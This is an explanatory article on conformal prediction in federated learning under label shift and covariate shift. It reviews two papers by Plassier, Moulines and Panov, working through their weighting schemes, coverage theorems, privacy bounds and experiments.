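# Maxim Panov and coauthors on conformal prediction under label shift and heterogeneous data

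## What does a prediction set promise, and why do mixed data sources break the promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing the uncertainty in a model's output. Instead of a single answer, it returns a prediction set, which is a list of labels or an interval of numbers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. It works with any predictive model, however poor, and does not assume a particular shape for the data distribution. It does need calibration data, which are labelled examples that were not used in training and that resemble the cases the model will be used on.

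Those examples are often scarce. A small hospital may have a few dozen scans with confirmed diagnoses, and a phone may hold a few dozen photographs that its owner has tagged. Other hospitals and phones hold many more examples, but their patients and photographs differ. The goal is to use calibration data from all of them and still get a prediction set that is right for one's own cases.

Maxim Panov, an assistant professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, works mainly on uncertainty quantification, according to MBZUAI's profile page *Maxim Panov*. He is last author of two papers on this problem, both written with first author Vincent Plassier, of the Lagrange research centre and École Polytechnique in Paris, and Eric Moulines, of École Polytechnique and MBZUAI. Both papers concern federated learning, in which many parties, called clients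 here, train or calibrate a model together without pooling their raw data. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) covers clients that differ in how frequent each label is. *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2024, allows wider differences between clients.

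### Split conformal prediction

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes down to this:

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data and keep the rest as calibration data.
2. For each calibration example, compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction. For a classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
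3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user will accept.
4. For a new input, score every candidate answer and keep those at or below the threshold.

With 49 calibration points and α = 0.1, the rank is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the threshold is the 45th smallest score, which is 0.85 in this example. For a new scan, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.55, bronchitis 0.30, asthma 0.10 and no disease 0.05. Their scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so the prediction set contains pneumonia and bronchitis, the two labels that score no more than 0.85.

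A counting argument shows why this gives 90% coverage, where coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. Suppose the 49 calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering all 50 would not change their joint probability. Then the score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to have any of the 50 ranks. It is at or below the 45th smallest calibration score exactly when it has one of the lowest 45 ranks, which has probability 45/50. With n calibration examples and no ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

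The argument holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model or a badly chosen score leads to larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the method would return a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time.

### Coverage with one calibration set

The 90% above is an average over two kinds of chance: which new case arrives, and which 49 examples happened to make up the calibration data. This average is marginal coverage. A hospital, however, has one calibration set and may use the resulting threshold for months. What it will experience is calibration-conditional coverage, the coverage obtained with the set actually in hand, and that can be well above or below 90%. (Coverage for a particular patient is a further and harder matter.)

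For independent examples from one distribution, with no tied scores, Vovk showed that calibration-conditional coverage, meaning the coverage a given calibration set produces, exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 49 points and α = 0.1, this is Beta(45, 5), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in eight gives the hospital coverage below 85%. With 499 points, the standard deviation drops to about 1.3 points, and fewer than one set in a thousand gives coverage below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 points for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

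Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is enough for marginal coverage, but that the calibration-conditional result can fail without independent draws.

Very small clients are even worse off. With eight calibration points, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. Such a set meets the guarantee but is useless. Borrowing data is therefore worth some effort, and a client with 49 examples has a lot to gain from a pool of 1,000.

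### What goes wrong in a pool

In an invented example, several clients pool their calibration data, of which 5/6 has label A and 1/6 has label B. A is easy for the model to classify and B is hard, so B cases get higher scores. The pooled threshold covers 97% of the A cases and 55% of the B cases, so overall coverage is 5/6 × 97% + 1/6 × 55% = 90%. One of the clients, the target client, has data that is 20% A and 80% B.

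| Label | Share of pool | Share at target client | Coverage at pooled threshold | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 20% | 97% | 0.24 |
| B | 1/6 | 80% | 55% | 4.8 |

That client's coverage is 0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 55% = 63.4%, so its error rate is nearly 37% instead of the intended 10%. A client that sees only A has a milder problem, with 97% coverage and larger sets than it needs. More data of the same kind would not help either client, since even a pool of a million points would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. The counting argument no longer applies because a case from the target client is more likely than a typical pooled example to have a high score, so the ranks are not equally likely.

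This is an example of label shift, where clients differ in how frequent each label is, but inputs with a given label have the same distribution everywhere. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, motivate the assumption with medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. A pandemic changes how common a disease is but, one may hope, not the symptoms it causes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between clients, but the relation from input to label is the same everywhere. For example, two hospitals may treat patients of different ages, while the same age and test results imply the same risk at both.

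Label shift and covariate shift are both assumptions, and real clients can violate both at once, but they simplify the correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that correcting for an arbitrary shift requires the ratio of two joint distributions over inputs and labels. That ratio depends only on the label under label shift and only on the input under covariate shift, which makes it feasible to estimate.

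### Weighting the borrowed examples

This ratio, called the importance weight, is how many times as likely an example is under the target client's distribution as under the pooled one. In the invented case, the weight is 0.2 ÷ (5/6) = 0.24 for label A and 0.8 ÷ (1/6) = 4.8 for label B, so each B example counts as much as twenty A examples.

The threshold then becomes a weighted quantile, the score at which the examples' weights, added up from the lowest score, reach 90% of their total. At the old threshold they reach only 63.4%, so the new threshold must be higher. If it covers 99.5% of the A cases, it must cover about 87.6% of the B cases to bring the target client's coverage to 90%. Coverage for label B alone is still slightly below 90%, because the guarantee applies to the client's mix of cases as a whole.

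Reweighting cannot help when a label occurs in the target client's data but not in the pool, because the ratio of its probability at the client to its probability in the pool would be infinite. Every theorem in this line of work assumes that this does not happen.

Reweighting also reduces precision, since a few heavily weighted examples now largely determine the result. A common heuristic for the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 pooled points in the example, this is 1,000² ÷ 3,888, or about 257. Coverage would then vary with a standard deviation of around 2 percentage points, against 4.2 for a client relying on 49 examples of its own, so pooling still helps here.

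*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method with a proof. A calibration point with input Xᵢ receives the share w(Xᵢ) ÷ (Σ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)) of the total weight, where w is the importance weight, the sum runs over the calibration points and x is the new input. The new case's own share, w(x) over the same denominator, is placed at an infinite score because its true score is unknown. With the correct w, marginal coverage under the shifted distribution is at least 1 − α. Constant factors in w cancel, so w needs to be known only up to a constant factor.

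They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and resampled from the remaining half to shift two of the inputs. Ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage on unshifted test data and 82.2% on shifted data, against a target of 90%. Weighting with the true ratios raised the average on shifted data to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from trial to trial. They then ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only as many calibration points as the effective sample size. Coverage varied by nearly the same amount, which is decent support for the heuristic.

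Weights estimated from unlabelled inputs did just as well on average, at 91.0%, whether the estimator was logistic regression or a random forest. This test was easier than estimating a ratio of densities over images, because it had few input variables and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas extended the method to label shift, where the weight depends on the label, which is unknown for the new case. They test each candidate label in turn and use its weight in the denominator, so each candidate has its own threshold. In the invented example with 1,000 pooled points, the share placed at infinity is 0.02% when testing candidate A and 0.48% when testing candidate B, so the threshold for B is slightly more generous. If the weights are known, coverage is again guaranteed to be at least 1 − α.

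When the weights are unknown, one can estimate them from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Podkopaev and Ramdas did this in a simulation with three classes and on a wine-quality dataset. In both cases, the corrected sets came much closer to the desired coverage than the uncorrected ones. On the wine data, estimated weights did slightly worse than true ones. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for estimated weights, since they proved only that coverage approaches the desired level as the samples used for estimation grow.

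Weights can be avoided altogether by computing a separate threshold for each label from the examples of that label. Coverage then holds for each label, and therefore under any label shift. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the sets become very large unless every label has plenty of calibration examples. This requirement is hard to meet with a hundred or a thousand classes.

### The sum over N! orderings

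The simple weights are exact when the calibration points are independent draws from one distribution and only the new case comes from another. A federated pool does not meet this condition, because each client contributes a fixed number of points from its own distribution. The calibration points therefore differ in distribution from one another as well as from the new case.

Tibshirani and colleagues also have a theorem for this situation. It assumes weighted exchangeability, a looser condition that independent points from different distributions satisfy so long as their likelihood ratios exist. Each of the N + 1 examples (the N calibration points and the new case) is weighted by the probability that it is the target client's new case, given the values of all the examples but not which came from where. This probability is a ratio of two sums over ways of assigning the examples to the N +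 1 places, in which each assignment contributes the product of its likelihood ratios. The denominator covers all assignments, and the numerator covers only those that put the given example in the last place, which belongs to the new case.

The problem appears with just two calibration points. Let z₁ come from client 1, z₂ from client 2 and z₃ be the new case, and let w₁, w₂ and w* be the likelihood ratios of the two clients and the target. The weight of z₁ is proportional to w*(z₁) × [w₁(z₂)w₂(z₃) + w₁(z₃)w₂(z₂)]. If both calibration points came from the same distribution, w₁ and w₂ would equal 1, so the bracket would be 2 for every example and would cancel, leaving the simple weights. With different clients, the bracket varies between examples and has to be computed.

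For N calibration points, the bracket has N! terms, or about 6 × 10⁶² when N = 49. Many of the terms are equal, since swapping two points from the same client changes nothing, and grouping them shortens the sum considerably when there are only a few clients and labels. But the grouped sum still grows fast as the numbers of clients and labels increase. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the general computation as "combinatorially hard". Plassier and colleagues tried sampling some of the orderings at random for their 2024 paper, but the resulting weights varied too much to be useful.

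Both papers with Panov address this obstacle. In the first, Plassier and colleagues draw a random subsample of the pool that behaves almost like independent draws from a single mixture, so simple weights nearly apply. In the second, they keep every point, use simple weights anyway, and bound the resulting error.

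## How does the 2023 method correct for clients with different label frequencies?

Plassier and colleagues call their 2023 method DP-FedCP, short for differentially private federated conformal prediction. It starts with a trained classifier and assumes label shift. For one target client at a time, it estimates a weight for each label and draws a subsample of the calibration data for which simple weights are nearly exact. The clients and a central server then find the weighted threshold through repeated exchanges.

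### Weights from label counts

The importance weight of label y is w(y) = t(y) ÷ p(y), where t(y) is the label's frequency at the target client and p(y) is its frequency in the pool. Each client contributes to p(y) in proportion to its number of calibration examples.

Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so each client counts the labels in its training data. It adds random whole-number noise to every count to protect individuals' privacy, then raises any result below 1 to 1. The client sends these adjusted counts to the server, which computes the ratios.

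Raising low counts to 1 avoids division by zero, but it distorts the frequencies when there are many labels and few examples. Suppose a client has 500 training examples, with 90% spread over one group of 500 labels and 10% over another 500. Most of the second group's counts would be 0 and would be raised to 1. Even without noise, the first group's estimated share would fall from 90% to about 57%.

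One of the paper's experiments illustrates the weights using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It divides 5,000 calibration points among ten clients. Each client has its own main label, which makes up 55% of its data, and the other nine labels make up 5% each. The target, client 4, has 50 points, client 2 has 2,150, and the other eight have 350 each.

| Label | Share of pool | Share at client 4 | Weight |
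|---|---|---|---|
| Client 4's main label | 5.5% | 55% | 10 |
| Client 2's main label | 26.5% | 5% | 0.19 |
| Each of the other eight | 8.5% | 5% | 0.59 |

An example of client 4's main label therefore counts about 53 times as much as an example of client 2's.

### A subsample that removes the N! sum

To avoid the sum over orderings, Plassier and colleagues make the number of points from each client random instead of fixed. In effect, the server picks a client at random N/2 times, with probability proportional to the client's size, and the chosen client supplies its next unused example each time. The examples are then independent draws from the same pooled mixture, so the awkward factor in the weights cancels and the simple weights are enough.

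From here the method follows Podkopaev and Ramdas, with a separate threshold for each candidate label. The candidate's own share of the weight goes to a score of 1, the highest possible score here. The prediction set for input x is then

C(x) = {y : V(x, y) ≤ Q(y)}

where V is the nonconformity score and Q(y) is the weighted 1 − α quantile of the subsample's scores for candidate y.

The draws fail to be independent only if the server requests more examples from a client than the client has. To make this unlikely, the method uses half the data, so the server requests half of each client's examples on average. Client 4 has 50 examples and receives 25 requests on average, and the chance of more than 50 requests is about three in a million. The risk is higher for very small clients. If every client held a single example, the server would request two or more from about 9% of them.

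The subsample of 2,500 points has an average weight of 1 and an average squared weight of about 5.74, so its effective sample size is 2,500 ÷ 5.74, or about 435. By the usual heuristic, coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for client 4's 50 points alone. The full pool would have an effective sample size of about 870, so discarding half the pool halves the effective sample size, a loss the 2024 method avoids.

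### What the coverage theorems guarantee

Theorem 2.2 covers the case of exact weights. It states that marginal coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

6/N + (36 + 6 log N) × W²/N + (14 log N/N) × Σ √Nᵢ

where W is the largest weight, Nᵢ is the number of calibration points at client i, and the sum includes only clients with fewer than 12 log N points. If the weights stay bounded and no client is that small, the error shrinks in proportion to log N / N.

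For CIFAR-10, the three terms are about 0.001, 1.74 and 0.17, and add up to about 1.9. A coverage error cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this scale. The same calculation for the paper's other two experiments, described below, gives the following results.

| Experiment | Calibration points | Largest weight | Effective size of subsample | Target's own points | Bound on coverage error |
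|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,050 | 6 | 107 | 50 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10 | 435 | 50 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 40,000 | 8.2 | 2,700 | 500 | 0.17 |

Only the ImageNet bound has any content. With a 90% target, it guarantees coverage of at least 73%.

The bound in Theorem 2.2 is much looser than necessary, and the subsampling idea is sound even where that bound is too weak to guarantee anything. Unless some client runs out of examples, the subsample consists of exactly independent draws, so the existing theorem for weighted conformal prediction guarantees at least 90% coverage. In the CIFAR-10 setting, coverage with exact weights can therefore fall below 90% by at most the probability that a client runs out, which is a few millionths. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on coverage of about 90.4%.

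Errors in the estimated weights are a bigger concern. Theorem 2.4 accounts for them with a term R, which is half the sum, over all labels, of the absolute difference between the target client's true label frequency and the frequency implied by the estimated weights. If client 4 estimated its frequencies from 50 training labels, R would average about 0.14, even with no noise in the counts and a perfectly known pool. In the worst case, coverage would fall by about 14 percentage points, but only if the prediction sets always contained the labels whose frequency was overestimated and never those whose frequency was underestimated. If the sets cover all labels about equally well, errors in the weights have little effect.

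The first term in the paper's general bound on the average of R is 6/√M, where M is the number of training labels at the target client. For 50 labels, this term alone is 0.85. Plassier and colleagues conclude that a client with few labels should not estimate its own weights, and recommend estimating them for a group of clients with similar label distributions. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) builds the uncertainty in the weights into the prediction set.

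Both theorems concern marginal coverage. Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*, criticise the method for giving no calibration-conditional guarantee and for needing many rounds of communication.

### Finding the threshold without collecting the scores

The rounds are needed because the server is not supposed to see the scores and so cannot sort them. DP-FedCP instead treats the threshold as the solution to a minimisation problem. For a score v and a proposed threshold q, the pinball loss is

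S(q) = (1 − α)(v − q) if q ≤ v, and α(q − v) if q > v

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 per unit of distance when the threshold q is below the score and 0.1 per unit when it is above. Raising q slightly increases the total loss at a rate of 0.1 for each unit of weight below q and reduces it at a rate of 0.9 for each unit above. The two effects balance at the weighted 90% quantile, where nine times as much weight lies below q as above.

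This loss has a corner at q = v, where its slope jumps from −0.9 to 0.1. The convergence proof needs a slope that changes gradually, so the method replaces the loss with its Moreau envelope:

S_γ(q) = the minimum over r of [S(r) + (r − q)²/(2γ)]

The envelope rounds off the corner over an interval of width γ and keeps the same slopes outside it. Theorem 3.1 shows that this moves the threshold by at most γ, which is one millionth in the experiments.

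The clients and the server then minimise the total loss by federated averaging:

1. The server sends the current threshold to the participating clients.
2. Each client computes the slope of the smoothed loss on its own weighted scores, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and moves the threshold a small step downhill. It does this K times.
3. Each client returns its total movement and the average of the thresholds it passed through.
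4. The server averages the movements, giving each client its share of the total importance weight, and updates the threshold.

After T rounds, the server outputs the average threshold over the whole run. The experiments used K = 20 local steps, T = 200 rounds and a step size of 0.001, with every client taking part in every round.

These settings are far outside what the convergence theory covers. Theorem 4.1 requires a step size of at most γ/10, or 10⁻⁷, and the experiments used steps 10,000 times that size. The permitted steps would have been useless, since without noise 4,000 of them could move the threshold by less than 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coverage guarantee in Theorem 4.3 depends on the optimisation error, and reaching its log N / N rate takes about N⁴ rounds. For 5,000 calibration points this is roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ rounds, while the experiments used 200.

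The practical settings may still be reasonable, because the loss is convex in a single variable, and small fixed steps on such a loss generally settle near the minimum whether or not its corners are smoothed. But the support for the algorithm as run, with estimated weights and a threshold found in 200 rounds, comes from experiments.

### The experiments

All three experiments aimed for 90% coverage and compared DP-FedCP with a threshold from the target client's data alone, a threshold from the pooled scores without weights, and a weighted threshold computed from the true label frequencies (the "oracle").

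A candidate label's nonconformity score was the total probability the model assigned to the labels it ranked higher, plus a random fraction of the candidate's own probability. For example, if a model assigns 0.55 to pneumonia and 0.30 to bronchitis, the score for bronchitis is between 0.55 and 0.85.

The simulated experiment had two clients and three labels, with the points for each label drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. Client 1 had 1,000 calibration points, with label frequencies of 80%, 10% and 10%. Client 2, the target, had 50 points, with frequencies of 10%, 10% and 80%. Over 1,000 runs, client 1's scores largely determined the unweighted pooled threshold, while the local threshold was unreliable because it used so few points. DP-FedCP did much better than both and came close to the oracle.

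For CIFAR-10, Plassier and colleagues used a pre-trained ResNet-56 image classifier and split the data into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. DP-FedCP, run without privacy noise, again clearly outperformed the two unweighted methods and was nearly indistinguishable from the oracle. They describe the coverage of both unweighted methods as invalid, but that description is too harsh for the local method. With 50 calibration points from the right distribution, its average coverage should be about 90.2%. Its weakness is the variation around that average.

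The CIFAR-10 pool also contained less information than its size suggests. The half of the CIFAR-10 test set used for calibration has only about 500 images per class, but the design requires about 1,325 examples of client 2's main label. Many of these must be repeats, which fits the paper's description of the label shift as created by resampling.

The team designed the ImageNet experiment to be harder. They ranked ImageNet's 1,000 classes by average nonconformity score under a pre-trained ResNet-152. Ten clients, each with 3,950 calibration points, drew 90% of their data from the 500 lowest-scoring classes. The target client, with 500 points, drew 90% from the 500 highest-scoring classes, so the unweighted pooled threshold is bound to be too low for it. DP-FedCP reached valid coverage across 1,000 runs, and still did when the team varied the 90% share, with 100 runs at each value.

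These results are good evidence that the weighting works when label shift holds. The experiments guaranteed label shift by drawing all clients' examples of a given label from the same set of images or the same normal distribution. They are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for hospitals whose scans of the same disease look different. The plots also show coverage without set size, so readers can't tell how many labels a user would have to consider.

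### What the noise protects

Differential privacy limits how much an algorithm's output can depend on one person's record. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy.

Theorem 4.4 gives a noise level for the threshold search. When all clients take part in every round, it requires

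σ ≥ 2√[(Kλ/ε) × (1 + 24√T × log(1/δ′)/ε)], with δ′ = 1 − [(1 − δ)/(1 + √ε)]^(1/T)

where λ is the largest share of the total importance weight held by any client. In the ImageNet experiment this is the target client's share, about 0.092. The second column below solves the formula for ε, with K = 20, T = 200 and δ = 10⁻⁵, at the four noise levels that Plassier and colleagues tested.

| Noise σ | ε from Theorem 4.4 | ε from a standard calculation |
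|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 50 |
| 30 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 60 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The printed formula gives a factor of about 66,000 for noise of 10 and about 3.3 for noise of 100, but it can't be right as printed. The noise it requires stays finite as δ approaches zero, yet no finite amount of Gaussian noise gives a guarantee with δ = 0. The error seems to be in how the proof divides δ among the rounds. At σ = 10, the proof allows each round a failure probability δ′ of about 0.7%, although all 200 rounds together are supposed to stay within 0.001%.

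The last column uses a textbook rule for repeated Gaussian noise, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)), with ρ = KT/(2σ²). Here the run consists of KT = 4,000 noisy slopes, and we assume, as the paper does, that one record can change each slope by at most 1. The resulting values of ε are probably too high, because one record among hundreds has only a small effect on its client's average slope.

A slope is at most 0.9 in size, so even a noise level of σ = 10 is more than ten times the largest possible slope, and the method relies on averaging over clients, steps and rounds. At σ = 100, noise alone shifts the shared threshold by about 0.13 per round (one standard deviation), on a scale from 0 to 1. Plassier and colleagues found that coverage became less reliable as they increased the noise.

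These values of ε are for a single threshold, but DP-FedCP computes one for each candidate label, and the privacy losses accumulate. For 1,000 ImageNet labels at σ = 100, the standard calculation gives an ε of about 300, up from 3.2 for one threshold. Most of this increase seems avoidable, because the thresholds differ only in the small share of weight assigned to the candidate label. The server could compute one threshold using the largest such weight and apply it to every label, which would make the prediction sets slightly larger. Releasing the noisy label counts adds a separate privacy loss.

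The guarantee in Theorem 4.4 also covers only what a third party could learn from the algorithm's outputs, not what the server could learn. Algorithm 2, the paper's listing of the full method, has the clients compute their nonconformity scores and send them to the server, which would expose the data that the noisy search is meant to keep local. The search doesn't need clients to send their scores, because each client can compute its slopes from its own scores.

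## How does the 2024 method handle wider differences between data sources?

In their 2024 paper, Plassier and colleagues apply simple weights to the whole pool, including the half that the 2023 method discards. They also drop the restriction to label shift. Their theory covers any difference between clients as long as the weights are known, but their experiments test only covariate shift.

### One ratio for the whole pool

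Suppose calibration point k comes from its own distribution Pₖ. The method averages all N of these into a single calibration distribution, P_cal, and compares the target distribution with that average:

λ(x, y) = P_test(x, y) ÷ P_cal(x, y), where P_cal = (P₁ + … + P_N) ÷ N

Writing λₖ for the weight of calibration point k, the points and the new case receive these shares of the total:

pₖ = λₖ ÷ (λ(x, y) + Σ λₗ) and p_new = λ(x, y) ÷ (λ(x, y) + Σ λₗ)

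The threshold Q(x, y) is again the weighted 1 − α quantile of the scores, with the new case's share of the weight placed at infinity. The prediction set contains every y whose score is at most this threshold, C(x) = {y : V(x, y) ≤ Q(x, y)}.

If all the calibration points come from one distribution, these are the exact weights of Tibshirani and colleagues. Otherwise they are an approximation, and the earlier example with two calibration points shows what it changes. The exact weight of z₁ was proportional to w\*(z₁) × [w₁(z₂)w₂(z₃) + w₁(z₃)w₂(z₂)]. The 2024 weight is proportional to

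w\*(z₁) × [w₁(z₂) + w₂(z₂)] × [w₁(z₃) + w₂(z₃)]

Expanding this product gives the two exact terms and two extra ones, w₁(z₂)w₁(z₃) and w₂(z₂)w₂(z₃). The extra terms describe cases where both calibration points come from the same client, which the design rules out. Including them makes the calculation inexact but reduces the sum over N! orderings to a simple product.

The approximation is still right on average. For any score v, adding the weights of the calibration points that score at most v and dividing by N gives an expected value exactly equal to the probability that a target case scores at most v. The differences between clients cancel because the denominator of λ is the average over clients.

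Plassier and colleagues illustrate the method with a synthetic regression problem. The inputs follow a normal distribution N(3, 2) at the source and N(5, 2) at the target, and the calibration set has 80 source points and 20 target points. If 2 is the variance, the weight is

λ(x) = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8e^(4 − x))

The weight is about 0.42 at x = 3, 1 at x = 4 and 2.0 at x = 5. It never exceeds 5, because the target's own data make up a fifth of the pool. Without them, the weight would be e^(x − 4), which has no upper limit and is about 55 at x = 8. Including the target's data also ensures that the pool covers every kind of case the target can produce.

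### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 2.1 concerns calibration-conditional coverage. It assumes exact weights and no tied scores. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate exceeds α by less than

τ = (1/N) × √[8 log(6/δ) × Σ (4σₖ² + E[λₖ]²)]

where E[λₖ] is the mean weight of a point from Pₖ, and σₖ (its sub-Gaussian parameter) limits how widely the weight varies around that mean. In the other direction, the error rate falls below α by less than (τ + 3m/N) ÷ (1 + m/N), where m is the mean weight of a target case. If the weights stay bounded, both limits shrink in proportion to 1/√N, as they do for ordinary conformal prediction.

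The paper prints log(1/6δ) instead of log(6/δ), as does the AISTATS version. This must be a misprint, since the number under the square root would be negative for any δ above 1/6. The proof in Appendix A gives log(3/δ) for each side and so log(6/δ) for both. The proof also omits a factor of two in Lemma B.3. Restoring it would double τ without changing the rate.

The proof compares the weighted distribution of calibration scores with the target's true score distribution. If the two never differ by more than τ, the actual error rate is within τ of the intended one. The shares pₖ depend on one another through their common denominator, so the proof replaces that denominator with its expected value, N. This makes the weighted points independent, and the proof bounds the resulting error separately. It then bounds the largest gap between the two distributions with an extension of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz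 inequality, a classical limit on how much a sample's distribution can differ from the true one.

The constants are too large for the bound to be useful at the scale of the experiments. In the synthetic example, all weights lie between 0 and 5, so 2.5 is a safe value for every σₖ. With N = 100 and δ = 0.1, τ is then about 2.9, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even with the smallest values of σₖ that the definition allows, τ would be about 1.2. With σₖ = 2.5, the pool would need about 1,100 points for the theorem to guarantee any coverage, and about 345,000 to reduce τ to 0.05.

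Theorem 2.2 covers the average error rate over all calibration sets, which differs from α by at most

19σ√(log(4N)/N) + 18E[λ²]/N

where σ is a similar limit on the variation of the weights and the expectation is over target cases. In the example, this comes to about 13, so it is empty too.

### Average error against spread

The error bound for the 2023 method's marginal coverage shrinks like log N / N, while the bound for the 2024 method shrinks more slowly, at roughly 1/√N. The slower rate may come from the proof rather than the method. The proof compares the actual pool with N independent draws from the mixture and adds the typical size of the difference to the bound, although positive and negative differences should largely cancel in an average.

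The 2024 method varies less from one calibration set to another because it uses twice as much data. Plassier and colleagues conjecture that this explains its better results more than any gain in average coverage does. To test the conjecture, they ran the synthetic example 500 times with a small neural network and a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Calibration data | Coverage (mean ± standard deviation) |
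|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 80 source + 20 target | 91.03 ± 4.86% |
| 2023 method | 80 source + 20 target | 92.28 ± 5.97% |
| Sampled orderings | 80 source + 20 target | 82.35 ± 3.94% |
| Unweighted | 80 source + 20 target | 81.75 ± 5.55% |
| Simple weights | 80 source | 92.96 ± 5.31% |
| Unweighted | 80 source | 79.16 ± 6.88% |
| Unweighted | 20 target | 90.26 ± 6.58% |

The effective sample size explains the spreads well. The average squared weight in the pool is about 2.15, so 100 points are worth about 46 equally weighted ones, and a subsample of 50 is worth about 23. The usual heuristic then predicts standard deviations of 4.3 points for the 2024 method, 6.0 for the 2023 method and 6.4 for the target's own 20 points. All three are close to the reported values. (The paper mentions 20 test points, but chance alone would then spread the measured coverage by 6.7 points, so the test sets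 must have been larger.)

The 2023 method's average coverage is further from 90% than the 2024 method's, even though the 2023 method has a better theoretical rate. This is probably because halving the sample size roughly doubles the new case's weight at infinity, which raises the threshold.

The gain over purely local calibration is modest here. The 80 borrowed data points help about as much as 26 more of the target's own would, reducing the standard deviation from 6.58 to 4.86 points.

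### The image experiments

The other experiments use image classifiers trained on clean photographs. Some clients have clean images and others have altered ones, which creates covariate shift.

| Dataset | Clients | Calibration images per client | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 25 | Gaussian blur, four levels including none |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Varied | Gaussian blur, four levels including none |
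| ImageNet-C | 20 | 50 | Half clean, half with defocus blur at one level |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 50 | Half clean, half artistic renditions |

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, which was repeated 100 times, every method except the unweighted pool reached 90% coverage. The 2024 method's prediction sets varied least in size. The paper also reports 92.28 ± 5.97% for the 2023 method on CIFAR-10, but that figure is repeated from the synthetic experiment.

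In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the team varied the number of calibration images. The 2024 method had the smallest spread and approached 90% coverage fastest, while the unweighted pool gave coverage that was too high or too low depending on a client's blur level. Results with CIFAR-10 were similar.

In the hardest test, ImageNet-C, the classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on clean images to 9% on those with the strongest blur. Coverage remained valid because the prediction sets grew. Over ten random splits of the data, the 2024 method produced slightly smaller sets on average than local calibration did, and their size varied much less. Results on ImageNet-R were similar.

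These results support the method, but the clients differ in a way that suits it unusually well. A sharp photograph rarely looks like a blurred one, so the ideal weights in the CIFAR-10 experiment are close to 4 for images at the target's own blur level and 0 for the rest. With these weights, the target would have about 250 useful calibration images instead of 25, with almost all the additional images coming from the nine other clients at its level. The experiment tests whether the method can recognise similar clients, but it provides less evidence about clients whose data overlap only partly, as two hospitals' patient data might.

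### The version that clients can run

The theorems assume exact weights and a threshold recomputed for each new case. Plassier and colleagues change both in practice.

To estimate the weights, each client describes its images with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions. It passes the images through the first layers of the classifier to get their features, then computes how frequent each label is and the mean and covariance of that label's features. The clients share these figures, and each can use them to estimate λ for its own images.

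This procedure cannot work as written for ImageNet. Each client has 500 images for fitting the mixture, but ImageNet has 1,000 labels. If each image were equally likely to have any label, only about 90 labels would have two or more images at a given client, and a usable covariance matrix needs more images than there are features. The team must have simplified the mixture, but they do not explain how.

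Sharing the means and covariances also weakens privacy. When a label has a single image, its mean is that image's features. The algorithm adds noise to the threshold search, as in 2023, but not to the means and covariances.

The second change is to use one threshold for all inputs, which avoids a new search for each case. This leaves out the new case's share at infinity and so lowers the threshold slightly. The lower threshold would reduce coverage by just under 2 percentage points on average in the synthetic example, and by less than 0.4 points with the 1,000 calibration images of the CIFAR-10 experiment and ideal weights. Errors in the weights are therefore the greater concern, and neither theorem accounts for them.

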